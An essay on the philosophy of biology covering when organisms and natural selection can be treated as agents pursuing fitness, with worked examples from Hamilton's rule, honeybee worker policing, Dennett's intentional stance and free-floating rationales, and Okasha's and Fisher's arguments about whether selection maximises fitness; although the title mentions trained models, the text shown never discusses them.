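# Treating Organisms as Agents Pursuing Fitness: Uses, Errors and the Case of Trained Models

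## What does it mean to treat an organism as an agent pursuing fitness?

Evolutionary biologists often explain what an organism does by describing it as an agent that is trying to survive and reproduce. Such explanations are common in the study of animal behaviour, signalling and life histories (the schedules on which organisms grow, breed and die), and biologists can use them without believing that the organism has plans. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, gives some typical examples in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022): swallows migrate because they want to escape the cold; female rats kill malformed pups because they know the pups will not survive and do not want to waste resources on them; and worker honeybees eat the eggs of other workers because they want the queen's offspring reared instead.

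All of these sentences can be true without a mind being involved, because each is shorthand for a claim about ancestors. Ancestral swallows differed in whether, and how far, they flew at the end of summer, and their young partly inherited the difference. Birds that left for warmer places raised more young than birds that stayed, so the disposition to leave spread. Among ancestral rats, mothers that gave up on doomed pups had more milk and time for pups that could live. The honeybee sentence means that genes disposing workers to eat one another's eggs left more copies than genes disposing them to spare the eggs. The reason depends on kinship, and explaining it requires some background first.

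Translating the sentences also shows what they leave vague. Barn swallows feed on flying insects, so "the cold" may really mean a shortage of food. Møller, van Nus and Hobson (2021), in *Rapid reduction in migration distance in relation to climate*, suggest that migratory birds probably evolved from resident ones when competition for limited resources sent some individuals to new sites. If they are right, a swallow "wants" food and space more than warmth, though the agent version sounds complete either way.

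### Selection, fitness and function

Natural selection happens when members of a population differ, offspring tend to inherit the differences, and the differences affect how many offspring individuals leave. Biologists say that selection "favours" a trait when the trait becomes more common because individuals with it leave more offspring than the rest, although no agent is doing the favouring.

Fitness is expected reproductive success relative to rivals over a stated period. It is an expectation because luck also affects how many offspring an organism leaves. A falling branch can kill a well-adapted bird without making it any less fit. Fitness is relative because whether four chicks is a good result depends on how many rivals raise. The period matters because a bird that exhausts itself on one huge brood may raise more chicks than its rivals this year but fewer over its lifetime.

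An adaptation is a trait that confers a fitness advantage and evolved for that reason, according to a definition Wilson quotes in a review of Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. The function of a trait is the effect for which it was selected. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, illustrates this with the stock example of the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump blood, because pumping helped ancestral animals with hearts to reproduce; the noise is a by-product. The sun also has effects, including keeping everything on Earth alive, but it has no function because no process of selection put it there for its warmth.

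One more distinction does a lot of work in this field. Mayr (1961), an evolutionary biologist writing in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire began its journey south on the night of 25 August. He found four answers, all of them legitimate:

- The warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter.
- It has inherited a constitution that makes it respond to certain cues, which the screech owl nesting next to it lacks.
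- The days had shortened past a threshold, which made it ready to go.
- A mass of cold air arrived that day and set it off.

Mayr called the day length and the cold air proximate causes, and the winter famine and the inherited constitution ultimate ones. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism that produces a trait now, while an ultimate explanation describes why the trait evolved. The two are compatible, and Mayr thought that many heated disputes in biology arose because one side gave a proximate explanation and the other an ultimate one. "The swallow wants to escape the cold" is an ultimate explanation phrased like a proximate one.

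### Relatives and Hamilton's rule

Counting an organism's own offspring is not enough to explain a bee that works for a queen's brood. The biologist W. D. Hamilton supplied the missing piece in 1964. An individual that helps a close relative to breed may thereby help copies of its own genes into the next generation, including whatever genes disposed it to help. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, states the resulting rule in its usual form: selection favours a helpful act when

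*rb* > *c*

where *c* is what the act costs the actor in fitness, *b* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is the relatedness between them. Relatedness measures how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the actor's genes. In ordinary sexual species it is one-half for full siblings, one-quarter for half siblings and one-eighth for cousins.

Inclusive fitness is the quantity behind the rule. It adds an organism's effects on its own reproduction to its effects on its relatives' reproduction, with each of the latter weighted by relatedness. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, write it for an individual that is a little more altruistic than average as

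*W* = *w̄* + (−*c* + *br*)Δ*z*

Here *w̄* is the population's average fitness, Δ*z* is how far the individual's altruism exceeds the average, and *b* and *c* are now effects per unit of extra altruism. Selection favours more altruism than the population currently shows when the bracket is positive, less when it is negative, and neither when it is zero.

Suppose a young bird helps at its parents' nest, later breeds, and then receives help from others. Wild and West warn that including both the help it gave and the help it got in its inclusive fitness counts some offspring twice and overstates the advantage of helping. The help it received should count towards the inclusive fitness of whoever gave it. Hamilton's procedure therefore removes the benefits an individual owes to its own unusually helpful neighbours, but keeps whatever everyone in the population gets on average. The individual's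 own conduct determines the remaining quantity. This is partly why inclusive fitness suits talk of agents so well, since it would be odd to give an agent a goal that depended on what others happened to do for it.

David Queller, an evolutionary biologist, shows how quickly the reasoning can go in his contribution to Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews of a book by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Will selection favour an allele (a variant of a gene) whose bearer gives one extra offspring to a full sibling and costs a half sibling three? Queller leaves the sum to the reader. The full sibling's gain counts 0.5 × 1 and the half sibling's loss counts 0.25 × 3, so the total is

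0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = −0.25

and selection does not favour the allele. The actor itself pays nothing in this case; a relative bears the loss, which is why both terms carry a relatedness. Had the half sibling lost only two offspring, the account would have balanced exactly. Queller's point is about speed. A population-genetic model, which tracks the frequency of the allele from one generation to the next, would reach the answer too, but it "is going to take you a while". One can always run the model afterwards as a check.

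Relatedness can explain why honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers. Workers cannot mate, but male bees hatch from unfertilized eggs, so a worker can still have sons. Ratnieks and Visscher, in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), put a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons, her brothers, at 0.25. Her relatedness to another worker's sons depends on how many males the queen has mated with. It is 0.375 if there was one, and less than 0.25 if there were more than two. Honeybee queens mate with ten to twenty. If ten males contribute equally, one fellow worker in ten is a full sister, whose sons are related to her by 0.375, and the other nine are half sisters, whose sons are related to her by 0.125. The average is 0.15. A worker that eats another worker's egg and so makes room for a brother therefore replaces a male related to her by 0.15 on average with one related by 0.25. Ratnieks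 and Visscher found that honeybee workers discriminated strongly against worker-laid male eggs. In colonies with a queen, only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

There are two reasons to be careful with the word "want" in this case. First, a worker's relatedness to her own sons is 0.5, so on relatedness alone she would gain most by laying eggs herself and eating everyone else's, not by simply rearing the queen's offspring. Second, kinship is not the only candidate explanation for why workers suppress one another's breeding. In *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, Hammond and Keller (2004) also consider the hypothesis that workers do this because worker breeding makes the whole colony less productive, and they complain that researchers had largely neglected this effect. Saying that workers "want the queen's offspring reared" fits both hypotheses, so it cannot show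 which is right.

Field researchers have also tried to estimate the terms of Hamilton's rule directly. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* reports one such attempt, on a small bird whose adults sometimes help at another pair's nest. Helpers survived less well afterwards, a loss of 0.0287 "genetic equivalents" (offspring weighted by relatedness), and their relatedness to the chicks they fed averaged only 0.16. The benefits, weighted the same way, still exceeded this loss.

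Allen points out that the true *b* and *c* in Hamilton's rule are effects on expected offspring, which cannot be observed directly, and that the contributions of several helpers may not simply add up. The standard remedy is to define *b* and *c* as slopes in a linear regression of offspring number on the tendency to cooperate. The rule is then correct for any single generation, but only because the calculation starts from the change it was supposed to predict. And if moderate help does good but a lot of help does harm, a straight line through the data explains little about why the behaviour spread. The rule is safest where effects are roughly additive, as they are by design in Queller's puzzle.

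### Agential thinking

Godfrey-Smith used the term "agential" for thinking of evolution as a contest between entities with agendas, goals and strategies. Veit complains that the literature had never properly defined the term, and defines agential thinking as modelling an entity or process as making choices in order to achieve a goal. The definition includes processes because some writers treat natural selection itself as the chooser, as in "Mother Nature chose". This practice is distinct from treating the organism as the chooser, and more contentious.

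The organism need not have a brain, or even move. Wilson's example is a cactus, which a biologist can treat as an agent whose goal is survival and whose strategy is its spines. Biologists use the idiom in technical work as well as in popular writing. To work out when selection favours leaving one's birthplace, Wild and West imagine a young animal that had meant to stay at home and then has a "change of heart". If it leaves, it dies on the way with probability *μ*, but it also frees a place that its stay-at-home relatives can compete for. If *z* is the proportion of young that already leave, selection favours more leaving as long as *r*(1 − *z*)/(1 − *μz*) exceeds *μ*. Wild and West say outright that the change of heart is not part of the biology. They use it to find the advantages and disadvantages of leaving, and the resulting inequality does not refer to it.

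### Three debates about goals

Okasha separates three settings in which people attribute goals to living things, and "goal" means something different in each.

The oldest debate concerns goal-directed processes, such as tadpoles becoming frogs, salmon returning to the stream where they hatched, and the human body keeping the water content of its blood near 90 per cent. Mayr held that such a process has an endpoint and runs under an evolved program, mainly a genetic one. The philosopher Ernest Nagel preferred to judge by behaviour. On his view, a goal-directed system can reach the same end by different routes and compensates for disturbances. Okasha objects to both accounts. No one has found a version of Nagel's that both excludes a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl and picks out one definite goal for each process, and the genome responds too much to its surroundings to be a program except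 metaphorically. Okasha thinks these processes may share only the impression they make on human observers.

Students of animal behaviour debate the narrower question of whether an animal acts because it represents a goal in its mind. They treat a moth flying towards a light as an example of mere instinct, although it is goal-directed by the standards of Mayr and Nagel. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test with rats that press a lever for food. If a rat keeps pressing after the experimenter has conditioned it to dislike the food, it is acting out of habit. Behaviour that looks like planning can also follow a simple rule. Experiments found that hunting *Portia* spiders, which take long detours to reach prey they can no longer see, steer by a rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

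The remaining setting is evolutionary explanation, where organisms are treated as agents pursuing fitness. A honeybee's nervous system is too simple, and its behaviour too rigid, to make it plausible that the bee eats eggs because of a literal desire about the queen's offspring. Okasha argues that this does not matter so long as everyone understands that "goal" here means what the behaviour evolved to do. Whether an animal also has a corresponding motive is a separate question.

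### What the agent adds to the function

In the older debate, a behaviour's goal could differ from its function. Some freshwater plankton rise and sink each day so as to stay in roughly constant light, so by a behavioural test constant light is their goal. The behaviour's function is the advantage that made it spread, which is probably that it keeps the plankton away from predators. Evolutionary talk of agents defines the goal as the function, so avoiding predators becomes what the plankton are "trying" to do. If a goal is only a function under another name, one might wonder why biologists use the idea.

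In Okasha's account, we attribute functions to traits and goals to whole organisms. A meerkat's alarm call has a function, but the meerkat itself has the goal of warning its companions. Similarly, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

Saying that an organism has goals claims more than saying that its traits have functions. A biologist can assign functions one trait at a time (spines deter grazers, roots take up water) without any view on how the traits fit together. Calling the cactus an agent implies that finding water and deterring grazers are sub-goals that serve a single goal, fitness. Okasha calls this condition unity of purpose, and whether an organism meets it is an empirical question.

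Describing organisms as agents is riskier than describing their traits as having functions, and Veit concludes that it should be more controversial. Most philosophers of biology now accept that a history of selection is enough to give a heart a literal purpose, but they have not agreed on what would justify saying that an organism makes choices. Yet biologists have tended to be suspicious of "purpose" and relaxed about "strategy", which Veit finds puzzling.

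## Can there be reasons in nature that no creature has in mind?

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, thought that we may describe an organism as making choices if the description predicts what it will do. He began with people, whose behaviour we predict all day from what we think they believe and want, though we rarely know anything about the state of their brains. In *True Believers* (1981), an essay later included in his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he compared this method with two others and applied it to things much simpler than people.

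### Three stances and a clam

Taking the physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does who knows what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Taking the design stance means ignoring the make-up, assuming the thing has a certain design, and predicting that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the outside, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But predicting what the clock will do when full of liquid helium requires the physical stance. Dennett thinks hearts, kidneys and stamens also have designs, produced by natural selection rather than by an engineer.

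For the intentional stance, he gives a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its desires in the light of its beliefs.

Much depends on how Dennett decides which beliefs and desires an agent ought to have. He attributes to the agent a belief in every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. For desires, he starts with a basic list that includes survival, food, comfort and procreation, then adds whatever the agent believes to be the best means to them. He assumes perfect rationality at first and revises downwards as circumstances require.

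All three of Dennett's stances work on a clam that shuts when touched. A springy ligament at the hinge pushes the halves of the shell apart, and muscles pull them together. From the physical stance, someone who knew the state of the nerves and muscle fibres could calculate the forces on the shell from moment to moment. From the design stance, the muscles are there to keep predators out, so one predicts that a tap will close the shell and that it will open again later. From the intentional stance, the clam wants to stay alive and believes there is danger about, so it will not relax its grip until convinced that the danger has passed. Only the physical stance helps with a dead clam, whose shell gapes because the ligament still pushes and the muscles have stopped pulling.

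The intentional stance adds little to the design stance for a clam, because a clam has few ways of responding to danger. It adds more for an animal that might run, hide, fight or call for help, because nobody could list all its possible movements in advance.

The philosopher Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, doubts that anyone knows what an animal ought to believe. Natural selection favours useful beliefs, and false ones can be useful. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then treats every similar food as poison may be safer even if it is wrong most of the time. Dennett can start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward to allow for such errors. But each revision requires evidence about the particular animal, and after enough of them the assumption of rationality contributes little to the predictions.

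### Reasons without a reasoner

Some ground-nesting birds flutter away from an approaching predator as though they had a broken wing. Dennett wrote out the reasoning behind this distraction display from the bird's point of view, in a passage quoted in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (von Bülow, 2014). The bird cannot protect its chicks from a predator that finds them, and this predator will soon find them unless something distracts it. The predator would chase the parent if it thought it had a fair chance of a catch, and it would think so if it saw evidence that the parent could not fly. The bird should therefore feign a broken wing.

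Dennett did not suppose that any bird thinks this, but the argument is still a good one, and that is why the display exists. He used the term "free-floating rationale" for a reason that explains why a trait evolved even if no creature has it in mind. The display spread because ancestral birds that drew predators away raised more young than birds that did not, and the young inherited the tendency. The bird needs only a nervous system that starts the fluttering when a predator comes near the nest and stops it when the predator has gone far enough.

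Plants can have reasons in the same way. In *True Believers*, Dennett advises growers in places with late spring storms to plant apple varieties that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". A tree that loses its blossom to a storm bears no fruit that year, so it does better to wait until the warm weather is likely to last. But if it waits too long, its fruit may not have time to ripen. Wild trees whose buds opened at about the right time left more seedlings, which inherited the timing. A grower who picks a late-blooming variety has this reason in mind, but it was just as good a reason before anyone grew apples.

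Dennett later used the phrase "competence without comprehension" to describe any organism that does the right thing at the right time without understanding why it is right. Comprehension could still make the behavior more flexible. A bird that understood its own trick might use it to lure a rival away from food, or stop using it on a fox that had seen it before. Researchers can look for this flexibility when they want to know whether an animal grasps the reason for what it does.

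The example of the distraction display comes from Dennett's 1983 paper for students of animal behaviour, *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*. He thought they needed a way of describing animals that allowed talk of minds, which behaviourists avoided, without assuming a particular theory of how the animal processes information. He thought the intentional stance could serve in the meantime, and could even turn anecdotes into testable data. His main example was the vervet monkey, which appears to communicate with its companions.

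Suppose a monkey gives an alarm call when it sees a leopard. It may want its companions to believe that a leopard is near, or it may only want them to climb a tree. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, explains how one might tell these desires apart. If the calls always lead the others to climb, there is no need to mention their beliefs. But if the others respond in various ways, and the monkey calls whenever any of those responses would make sense with a leopard near, there is some support for saying that it wants them to believe a leopard is near.

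The 1983 paper also defended adaptationism, the practice of explaining traits by the advantages they gave. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had attacked this as the "Panglossian paradigm", after Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who thought everything was for the best. Dennett compared their arguments with those of the psychologist B. F. Skinner against explaining behaviour by mental states. He thought both sets of arguments identified real dangers in using such explanations carelessly, but gave no reason to stop using them. Assuming that an organism is well designed idealizes it, much as we idealize a person by assuming she is rational.

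### Real patterns

Dennett argued that beliefs and reasons are more than an observer's interpretation, even though they appear only from a certain stance. Anyone can choose whether to adopt this intentional stance, he said, but how well it works is an objective fact. He imagined Martians who could predict human affairs particle by particle, including the movements of a stockbroker's fingers as he telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. If they saw only particles, they would not notice that he could have placed the order with countless other movements and had the same effect on the market.

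In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) made the idea more exact with pictures of 900 dots. Each had ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white to form five black squares, with various amounts of random error added. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes far fewer, since about ten bits are enough to locate each exception. On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

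A real pattern can survive plenty of noise. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the errors one at a time costs more than sending the whole picture. But a code that exploits the rule, and the fact that only one dot in four breaks it, needs on average about

900 × (−¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾) ≈ 730 bits

plus a few more to state the rule. If half the dots are wrong, knowing the rule saves nothing and the pattern has gone.

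Saying that an animal "wants food and does what it thinks will get food" can compress its behaviour in a similar way. Bennett suggests this is legitimate when it unifies facts that would otherwise look unrelated, which he calls the unity condition. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. The link between chemical and movement already covers everything it does, so beliefs and desires add nothing. But if an animal responds to different sights, smells and sounds by running, swimming, climbing or killing, and these episodes have in common only that they tend to get it food, then mentioning food unifies them.

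Millhouse (2021) thinks it remains unclear how realist Dennett's account is, and proposes asking how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to interpret it that way. This requirement would make it harder to attribute beliefs to any system one chooses.

### Why Dennett draws no sharp line

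One can predict that a lectern will stay where it is by assuming that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to remain there. Dennett used this example to show what disqualifies an object from having beliefs. Everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, so treating it as an agent did not help them predict anything new.

A thermostat has a state that one could call the belief that the room is too cold. But the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about the state ties it to rooms or heat. Dennett imagines engineers giving the device an eye that recognizes shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. With each addition, the machine could do fewer other jobs, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its states are about the temperature of this room. Dennett sees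 no step at which as-if beliefs become real ones. He thinks that trying to sort the true believers from everything else would either go on forever or end in an arbitrary decision.

The philosophers Ringen and Bennett both challenged Dennett on this in 1993. According to Dennett's *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Ringen thought Dennett had to either explain purpose away as a product of mechanical selection or accept that some purposes are real and irreducible. Bennett wanted Dennett to adopt the unity condition as a minimum standard and stop talking of stances. He agreed that attributing beliefs can be more or less justified, but thought that for some things, such as thermostats, it isn't justified at all.

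Dennett replied that a genuinely purposive system, one that could be relied on to respond appropriately to new circumstances, is an ideal like a frictionless bearing, which nothing meets, including people. Selection can preserve a good variant only if one happens to arise. Some engineers are not much better, because they will adopt a good solution if it occurs to them, but it may not. Cleverer engineers do better, but Dennett saw only differences of degree between selection and engineers of either kind.

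He also held that we cannot say what an animal believes without assumptions about what it evolved to do. Bennett objected that people attributed beliefs to one another for centuries before evolutionary theory existed, and he seems to be right. Bennett instead uses evolution to help explain when an animal's past successes justify predictions about its behavior. Suppose an animal has obtained food by running, swimming and climbing, and now can get it only by digging. We may expect it to dig if it inherited a set of mechanisms that survived because they got food, or if it can learn from experience. Otherwise, its past successes might be a coincidence.

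### Does the rationale add anything?

Benzon (2015), in *An Inquiry into & a Critique of Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects that "free-floating rationale" is only another name for a pattern of objects and actions that we can already describe, and that the name tempts people to treat the pattern as an extra thing. He thinks that once we have described the bird, the predator, the chicks and the consequences for each, the term adds nothing of interest.

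Benzon is right that the rationale for the broken-wing display is not a further cause. Predators ate some broods and missed others, and the survivors inherited their parents' traits. But someone with a complete record of these events would still have to work out which features of the display mattered, and the rationale is a hypothesis about that. It implies that the display works only on an animal that would like to catch the parent. A cow may trample a nest, but it has no interest in chasing an injured bird. Killdeer, North American plovers that feign broken wings in front of predators, do respond differently to cattle, standing their ground or charging with their wings raised.

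Rationales are less reliable as forecasts of what will evolve. Some parasitic flatworms castrate the snails they live in, which gives the snails an excellent "reason" to evolve a defence. According to Dennett, Ringen thought that principles of optimal design predict that the best response will emerge. Dennett disagreed, because the snails may instead die out along with the parasites, or the two may coexist in a rough balance. A rationale explains a trait once the trait exists, but the explanation still needs checking against evidence from elsewhere, as Benzon says of patterns in general.

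### Mother Nature's beliefs

Dennett asked who, if not the bird, had recognized the reason for the broken-wing display, and answered: "Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody." He still thought we need the intentional stance to understand natural selection. Von Bülow tests this by asking which beliefs Mother Nature would have. She would want members of a population to reproduce. She would "believe" that good eyesight helps them do so, and therefore want them to have good eyes. For a population in dark caves, she would "believe" that the resources are better used for something else, and want them to have poor eyes or none.

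Von Bülow then asks whether such a belief could be false. In a small population, animals with poor sight might outbreed the others for a while by luck. In a large population over many generations, this is so unlikely that biologists who seemed to observe it would look for a hidden disadvantage of good eyesight. Mother Nature's settled beliefs are therefore always true, so "she chose good eyes because she believed they would help" means no more than "she chose good eyes because they help". Bennett makes a similar point about belief in general. If something is never mistaken and never ignorant, saying that it believes a claim is equivalent to saying that the claim is true.

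Von Bülow's argument does seem to rule out attributing beliefs to natural selection. One might object that selection makes mistakes when conditions change, since fish newly cut off in a dark cave still have the eyes that suited their ancestors. But we can describe this without a mistaken belief by saying that the eyes used to be useful and no longer are.

Von Bülow proposes a "selection stance", in which one assumes only that a process favours some quality and that the quality will increase. This does not do away with reasons that no creature has in mind, and he does not claim that it does. He admits that a biologist still has to adopt the intentional stance towards organisms, and consider what a predator wants and what would fool it, to see why a feigned injury helps a bird to reproduce. He rejects the idea that a reason is real only if somebody has appreciated it. Whether selection has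 a goal is a separate question, and Godfrey-Smith and Dennett disagree about whether talk of such a goal helps biologists or misleads them.

### The frog and the fly

Frogs snap at flies and at other small dark things that move past them. Suppose that in the ponds where frogs evolved, every small dark moving thing was a fly. A frog disposed to snap at flies would then have caught the same meals and left the same number of offspring as a frog disposed to snap at small dark moving things. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from cases like this that when two properties always occur together, natural selection cannot determine which of them a trait was selected for. If he is right, there would often be no fact about what an organism is "trying" to do, because functions and evolutionary goals both depend on what traits were selected for.

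One reply is that frogs left more offspring because flies are nourishing, not because flies are small and dark. Frogs fed on dark pellets with no food value would starve, while frogs fed on flies bleached white would do well. Fodor could answer that nature never ran this experiment, but food kept the ancestral frogs alive and colour did not, whether or not anyone separated the two. According to Dennett, Ringen also thought that biologists can identify selection for a property without referring to what Mother Nature had in mind. Smallness, darkness and movement are part of the proximate explanation, because they set off the snap, while nourishment is part of the ultimate explanation of why frogs snap at all.

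This distinguishes food from darkness but not from flies. Stich asks whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right, that there is food there, or only that something tasty will end up in its mouth if it flicks its tongue. The history of selection seems to fit all three beliefs.

Bennett discusses error using the example of an animal that usually catches flies but sometimes takes a piece of bark blown past by the wind. We could say that it always thinks it is getting a fly and is sometimes wrong. We could also say that it thinks "fly" when it gets a fly and "bark" when it gets bark, or that it always thinks "fly or bark" or "something small and dark". Only the first description allows for mistakes, and Bennett agrees with Dennett that talk of beliefs is useless if we can never attribute error.

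Dennett appeals to evolution, arguing that if the behaviour spread because it led animals to eat flies, then taking bark is a mistake. Bennett thinks we can often settle the question without evolution by looking at the rest of the animal's life. If it has other ways of catching flies, and passes up every other chance to eat bark, then it wants flies and took the bark in error. If it does nothing else involving flies or bark, it may be better not to attribute beliefs in this case.

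Dennett accepted that some of these questions have no answer. He described a vending machine that accepts both American quarters and Panamanian quarter-balboas. Whether it makes an error when it accepts a quarter-balboa depends on what its owners want it for, and he thought there was no deeper fact to find about the machine or about more complicated cases. He also conceded that biologists cannot entirely overcome the practical difficulties of establishing selection for one property rather than another. For the frog, the remaining uncertainty is small. "It snaps to get food" and "it snaps to get small dark things" predict different results when frogs are offered worthless pellets. "Food" and "flies" lead to different predictions only when frogs meet flies that do not nourish them, or nourishing prey that are not flies.

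## Is natural selection itself an agent?

Biologists treat the frog as an agent when they write that it snaps in order to get food, and they treat natural selection as an agent when they write that nature gave the frog a fast tongue so that it could catch flies. They may have the same history in mind in both cases, in which frogs with faster tongues left more young, but Okasha defends the sentence about the frog, within limits, and advises against the one about nature.

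Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) calls the two practices type 1 and type 2. More descriptive names are organism-as-agent, for treating something that evolved as though it were pursuing a goal, and selection-as-designer, for treating the process that produced it that way. In an interview on the Big Biology podcast, *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, Okasha traces selection-as-designer back to Darwin, who wrote that natural selection was "daily and hourly scrutinizing" the world for any advantage. Darwin added that such phrases were only metaphors, and Okasha thinks he was too relaxed about them.

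The metaphor could mean that selection chooses rationally among variants, that it is a process with a goal, or that it has something like a mind, with intentions that biologists can work out. Okasha's book treats these readings separately, and they have different problems.

### Selection as a rational chooser

Economists call an agent rational if its choices are consistent, whatever goes on inside it, so natural selection could count as a rational chooser even though it has no mind. In simple cases, it does behave as if it had compared the alternatives and picked the better one. Suppose an asexual population contains one type whose members always have three offspring each and another whose members always have two. The ratio of the more fertile type to the other grows by half in every generation. If the more fertile type starts as 1 per cent of the population, it will be in the majority after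 twelve generations and make up 99 per cent after twenty-three.

This works because each type's fitness stays the same. Often a type's fitness depends on which other types are common, and then there may be no best type to pick. Male side-blotched lizards, for example, have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones. Blue-throated males guard their mates well against yellow-throated ones. Yellow-throated males look like females and sneak matings in the large territories of orange-throated males. Each colour does well when the colour it beats is common, so the most common colour keeps changing.

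Preferences fail the economists' test of consistency if they run in a circle, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. A selection process that replaces orange variants with yellow, yellow with blue and blue with orange fails the same test. Okasha points out that gene frequencies can cycle forever even in simple models of a single gene, with no chance events and no force except selection.

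### Selection as a process with a goal

A process might have a goal without making choices. To pass Nagel's behavioural test, it would have to keep reaching the same end despite disturbances. In the 1930s Sewall Wright, a founder of population genetics, described a landscape on which selection seems to do this. Each location stands for a mix of genes, and the height of the ground is the average fitness of a population with that mix. Under certain assumptions, selection moves a population uphill until it reaches a peak. If something knocks the population a little way down the slope, selection moves it back up.

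But the marble in the bowl also passes Nagel's test, and selection can keep a population from reaching a higher fitness. Suppose that animals with two copies of the usual version of a gene have a fitness of 1, those with two copies of a new version have 1.2, and those with one of each have 0.8. While the new version is rare, almost every copy is in an animal that also carries the usual one, so selection removes it. If the animals mate at random, the new version will spread only if chance first raises its frequency above one-third. An engineer who knew these numbers might accept some generations of lower fitness to reach the better design, but selection cannot favour a variant now because of what it would be worth later.

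Selection may even move a population downhill. Suppose that asexual organisms meet in random pairs once in their lives, and each either cooperates or defects. They inherit this behaviour from their parent, and it determines how many offspring they have:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator's offspring** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defector's offspring** | 5 | 1 |

If everyone cooperates, everyone has three offspring. A mutant that defects has five, so its type spreads. In general, if *p* is the proportion of cooperators, a cooperator can expect 3*p* offspring and a defector

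5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*

which is always larger. The average for the whole population is

*w̄* = 3*p*² + (1 − *p*)(1 + 4*p*) = 1 + 3*p* − *p*²

This is 3 when everyone cooperates, 2.25 when half do, and 1 when nobody does. If one individual in a hundred defects at the start, defectors will be in the majority by the ninth generation and exceed 99 per cent by the thirteenth. Selection is the only thing changing the population, and it has reduced mean fitness from about 3 to about 1. (Mean fitness here is the average number of offspring. Fitness relative to the population average always has a mean of one, so nothing could raise or lower it.)

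Competition between groups does not reliably solve the problem. A group of cooperators will outgrow a group of defectors, but free riders do better than altruists within each group. Darwin saw both effects, as Okasha explains in another interview, Mindscape's *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution*. A man ready to die for his tribe would often leave no children to inherit his nature, but a tribe with many such men would beat its rivals. Early models assumed that groups lasted for many generations of individuals, which gave the free riders time to take over. Biologists who study selection at several levels at once are now more optimistic about altruism, but the result still depends on the balance between the levels. Selection does not in general aim at the good of the group, any more than at the good of the population.

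### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which seems to rule out such a fall. He stated that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. A variance cannot be negative, so it seems that selection can never reduce mean fitness.

George Price explained in 1972 that Fisher had been describing only part of the change in mean fitness. Selection changes how common each gene is. The theorem gives the change in mean fitness that this would produce if each gene's average effect on fitness stayed as it was. For separate generations, the formula is

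change due to selection = (additive genetic variance in fitness) / *w̄*

where the additive variance is the part of the variation in fitness that comes from adding up the separate effects of genes. The effects themselves may also change, and Fisher counted this as a change in the environment, which for him included the other members of the population.

The theorem holds for the cooperators and defectors. When there are equal numbers of each, cooperators expect 1.5 offspring, defectors expect 3, and the mean is 2.25. Both types differ from the mean by 0.75, so the variance is 0.75², or 0.5625, and the formula gives

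0.5625 / 2.25 = 0.25

In the next generation, two-thirds of the population are defectors. If each type still had the same number of offspring as before, the mean would now be 2.5, exactly 0.25 higher. But everyone is now less likely to meet a cooperator. Cooperators now average only 1 offspring and defectors about 2.33, so the actual mean is about 1.89. In Fisher's accounting, this is a gain of 0.25 from selection and a loss of 0.61 from a worse environment. But the environment got worse because selection made defectors more common. If we count all the consequences of selection, it lowered mean fitness.

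The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner instead thinks the theorem identifies the individual organism as the agent in evolution and the maximization of her fitness as her agenda. According to Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. Okasha seems to be right, because the theorem relates one generation to the next and does not compare the things an organism could do. Even if Gardner is right, the agent is the organism, not natural selection.

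### Reading Mother Nature's mind

Biologists who ask what Mother Nature had in mind start from a finished trait and work backwards to its purpose, like an engineer who takes apart a competitor's machine to find out what each piece is for. This method doesn't require them to believe that natural selection makes consistent choices or improves the population. Dennett thinks it is an excellent way to do biology, and Veit quotes him as writing that the living world is "utterly saturated with design, with purpose, with reasons".

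Dennett defends this way of thinking in his contribution to the reviews by Dennett and colleagues. He would extend the intentional stance from people and animals to evolutionary processes. Godfrey-Smith had complained that talk of agents in evolution mixes the literal with the metaphorical, but Dennett doesn't mind this because he draws no sharp line between the two. He also points out that Godfrey-Smith uses such language himself, for instance when he writes of "dealing with" a problem by having one member of a group prevent the others from reproducing.

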